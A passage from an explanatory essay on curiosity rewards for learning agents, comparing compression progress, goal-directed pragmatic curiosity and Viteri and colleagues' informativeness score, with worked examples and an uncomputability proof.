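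The size of the reward depends on how the agent penalizes running time. If there is no penalty, the agent can keep a short piece of the sequence along with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. This description is about as short as one that contains the seed, so finding the seed gains almost nothing. If the penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time, the seed saves only about the logarithm of its own length, or 4 bits in this example. However, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress for agents too limited to run such searches, and those agents would earn the million bits.

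A limited learner can thus make both mistakes with the same sequence, ignoring it while its rule is hidden and overvaluing it when the seed appears. More computing power would correct both mistakes, but it wouldn't help with the book of digits, which has no rule to find.

### Measuring what is worth learning

Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and positive weight for things like the contents of books or pictures of human faces. He thinks people have such weights, since they are so interested in faces and in one another. He calls the result somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical. Someone still has to supply the weights, which would have to cover subjects the designer hasn't thought of.

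The OMNI framework (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to identify which task would be interesting to learn next, on the grounds that human writing contains many judgments of what is worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalize. They argue that a task could teach a person something but teach a machine nothing, because people and machines learn differently and know different things. They also argue that a language model can't tell what it is itself close to understanding, and that human judgment may be a poor guide to subjects no human has explored.

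In their own account, Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider how new data relate to the data an agent already has. New data may be random or contain a pattern of their own. The most interesting case, in their view, is when new data make old data easier to describe, or old data make new data easier to describe. The random digits relate to nothing else, whereas a law of motion could shorten the records of a thousand earlier observations. This measure needs no human judge. But it would undervalue an isolated fact that matters a great deal, such as which of two mushrooms is poisonous, because knowing it shortens hardly any other record.

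Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that a useful measure has to look ahead. In a large neural network, information gain, learning progress and compression progress are usually known only after training, but the agent must decide beforehand where to direct its effort. An ideal Bayesian agent could calculate its expected gain, but the computation needed to find its best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore predict future progress from past progress. They prove, under certain assumptions about which data are likely, that a learner's expected progress falls exponentially with the time since its last breakthrough. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer agreed with this. The result gives an agent a reason to abandon noise after a while, but the same rule would make it abandon a pseudorandom sequence, or any subject with a long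 stretch without progress before the next discovery.

Another approach uses the agent's goals to decide which facts count. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, start from expected free energy and choose the query *x* that maximizes

$$\beta\, I\big(s;(x,y)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\big]$$

where *y* is the result of the query, *s* is the quantity that the designer wants the agent to know about, *h* measures how far a result falls short of what the task requires, and β sets how much shortfall the agent will accept for a bit of information. The designer's choice of *s* does most of the work. Suppose an agent has to choose between a dark corridor and a noisy one, and *s* is which corridor is dark. Then reading the map earns 1 bit, while reading the book of digits earns nothing.

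In one test, a robot had to learn about a chemical plume to decide where to send a response team. The method reduced the risk in that decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling, which picks whatever looks best at the moment. In a search for drugs, it found an average of 9.75 previously unseen families of active molecules, compared with 2.00 for a greedy search. Greedy methods are easy to beat where exploration matters, but the results show that choosing what to be curious about can help.

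With this choice of *s*, the switches in the box room also earn nothing. The method therefore fails the test that an agent should be rewarded for learning new facts, which is the right result if the readings really are useless. The disagreement is about what an agent should do when it doesn't yet know which facts will be useful. A reward tied to present goals will miss facts that become important later, but rewarding any new fact will lead the agent to the random digits. A designer might include several possible future tasks in *s*, but would have to guess what they will be.

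### An agent with nothing left to learn

Once an agent has learned everything it can, the rewards that pass all five tests are zero or negative everywhere, so the agent has no reason even to eat. No improvement to the curiosity reward will fix this, because the reward is required to give nothing for known facts. In a large world, the agent may never run out of things to learn, but it may spend its time on digits instead.

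The agent therefore also needs goals, and these can conflict with its curiosity. Wei, who warned that gathering information can distract an agent from its task, explains why. In an ordinary decision problem, an agent's prospects generally improve as its beliefs become more certain, but a reward for learning makes uncertainty valuable too, because an uncertain agent has more to learn. A designer can reduce the weight on information, as in the formula above, but if the weight is too low, the agent won't be curious enough to find what it needs.

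### An alarm that may never ring

The five tests apply to one step at a time, but some choices can't be undone. In an example from the October 2026 preprint by Viteri and colleagues, a machine has an alarm that may never ring. The agent's first action commits it either to inspecting, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or to playing, which keeps a random display on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and gives each possible delay half the probability of the one before.

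In play mode, the display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a color that depends on a fair coin flip. After an inspection, the display stays blank. The agent knows these rules, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, every second observation shows whether the alarm is ringing.

Inspecting is better than playing in the sense that an agent that inspected can produce a fake record of playing with exactly the same probabilities as a real one. It copies its own alarm observations and makes up the digits and colors by the known rule. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because however long it has gone without hearing the alarm, its record would look the same whether the alarm rang later or never. At best it can guess what an inspection would have revealed.

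The table compares the two modes under several rewards, using Viteri and colleagues' formulas. With a discount, each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rare observations, over 1,000 steps | At most 65 | At least 85 |
| Surprise, with discount | 2.7 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Empowerment, average per step | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Information gain, with discount | 1.7 bits | 1.3 bits |
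| Information gain, without discount | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The bonus for rare observations is 1/√*n*, where *n* is one more than the number of times the agent has seen the same symbol before. After an inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so the bonus soon becomes small. In play mode, the colors and digits spread the observations over more symbols, so each symbol stays rarer and the bonus stays larger. Surprise can't distinguish the answer from a random picture, because the first observation brings 2 bits in either mode. After that, only play mode brings more, 1 bit each time the display changes color. Empowerment favors play because the agent can choose the digit. The agent learns nothing from the digit, but losing control of it would lower empowerment by 1 bit at every display step.

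With a discount, information gain is higher for inspecting than for playing, because the information arrives sooner. Inspecting gives 1 bit at once, and the alarm observations supply the other bit, about when the alarm will ring if it does. In play mode, both bits have to come from the alarm observations, so the information arrives later. Without a discount, the delay doesn't matter and the two modes tie. They tie even though no length of silence in play mode rules out a later alarm, because information gain is averaged over the agent's beliefs, which give very late alarms little weight.

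The preprint also gives an example in which compression progress can fail. Pressing one button reveals a hidden bit about the world, and pressing the other shows the result of a coin flip. Whichever the agent presses first, the machine repeats that answer forever. Like the random digits, the coin flip is as easy to store as a useful fact. Both buttons produce the same kind of record, so a compressor that has no information about which button matters can't favor the right one. For any such compressor, the buttons can be wired so that an agent can maximize its reward by pressing the wrong one.

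Viteri and colleagues define a score that avoids these failures. They list the experiments an agent could have carried out from the start, each with a fixed number of steps. The list is infinite but comes as close as one likes to every possible experiment. For each experiment *j*, they ask how accurately the agent's own record, after enough time, can reproduce the results that the experiment would have given. The error *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* is the one in the least favorable possible world. The score of a policy π is

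$$J(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

where the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* are positive and add up to 1. A policy that inspects can reproduce every experiment and scores 1. A policy that plays has an error of 1/2 on the experiment of inspecting, so it scores less. More generally, the score rises whenever one policy's record can do everything another's can and something more.

The designer must still judge what is worth learning when choosing the weights. Suppose a machine hides two bits and the agent can only ever see one of them. Neither choice is better in Viteri and colleagues' sense, so which bit the agent reads depends on the weights. An experiment that reads random digits counts like any other unless the designer gives it a small weight.

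No algorithm can compute the score for every policy. The proof uses a machine that hides one bit, which the agent can reveal at any time or leave hidden by waiting. For any computer program, there is a policy that, at step *t*, runs the program for *t* steps, then reveals the bit if the program has finished and waits otherwise. If the program ever finishes, the agent gets the same score as one that reveals the bit immediately, because the score doesn't depend on when the bit is revealed. If the program never finishes, the agent waits forever and gets a lower score. An algorithm that could compute every policy's score to any desired accuracy could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

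The same proof applies to any score that never ranks a less informative policy above a more informative one and that ranks revealing the bit at once above never revealing it. But the proof is about evaluating arbitrary policies, and a designer may only need to find a good policy. Finding one is easy on this machine, because the agent should just reveal the bit.

Viteri and colleagues also tested simpler, computable versions of their score on 22 small sets of possible worlds. Each agent planned three steps, and the researchers measured how well its record could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. The version that minimized the average error beat a reward for squared changes in belief in 18 cases, lost in two, and tied in two. The researchers don't claim that their approach is better in general, because they designed the comparison after looking at these cases and an earlier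 benchmark had shown no wins over the same reward.
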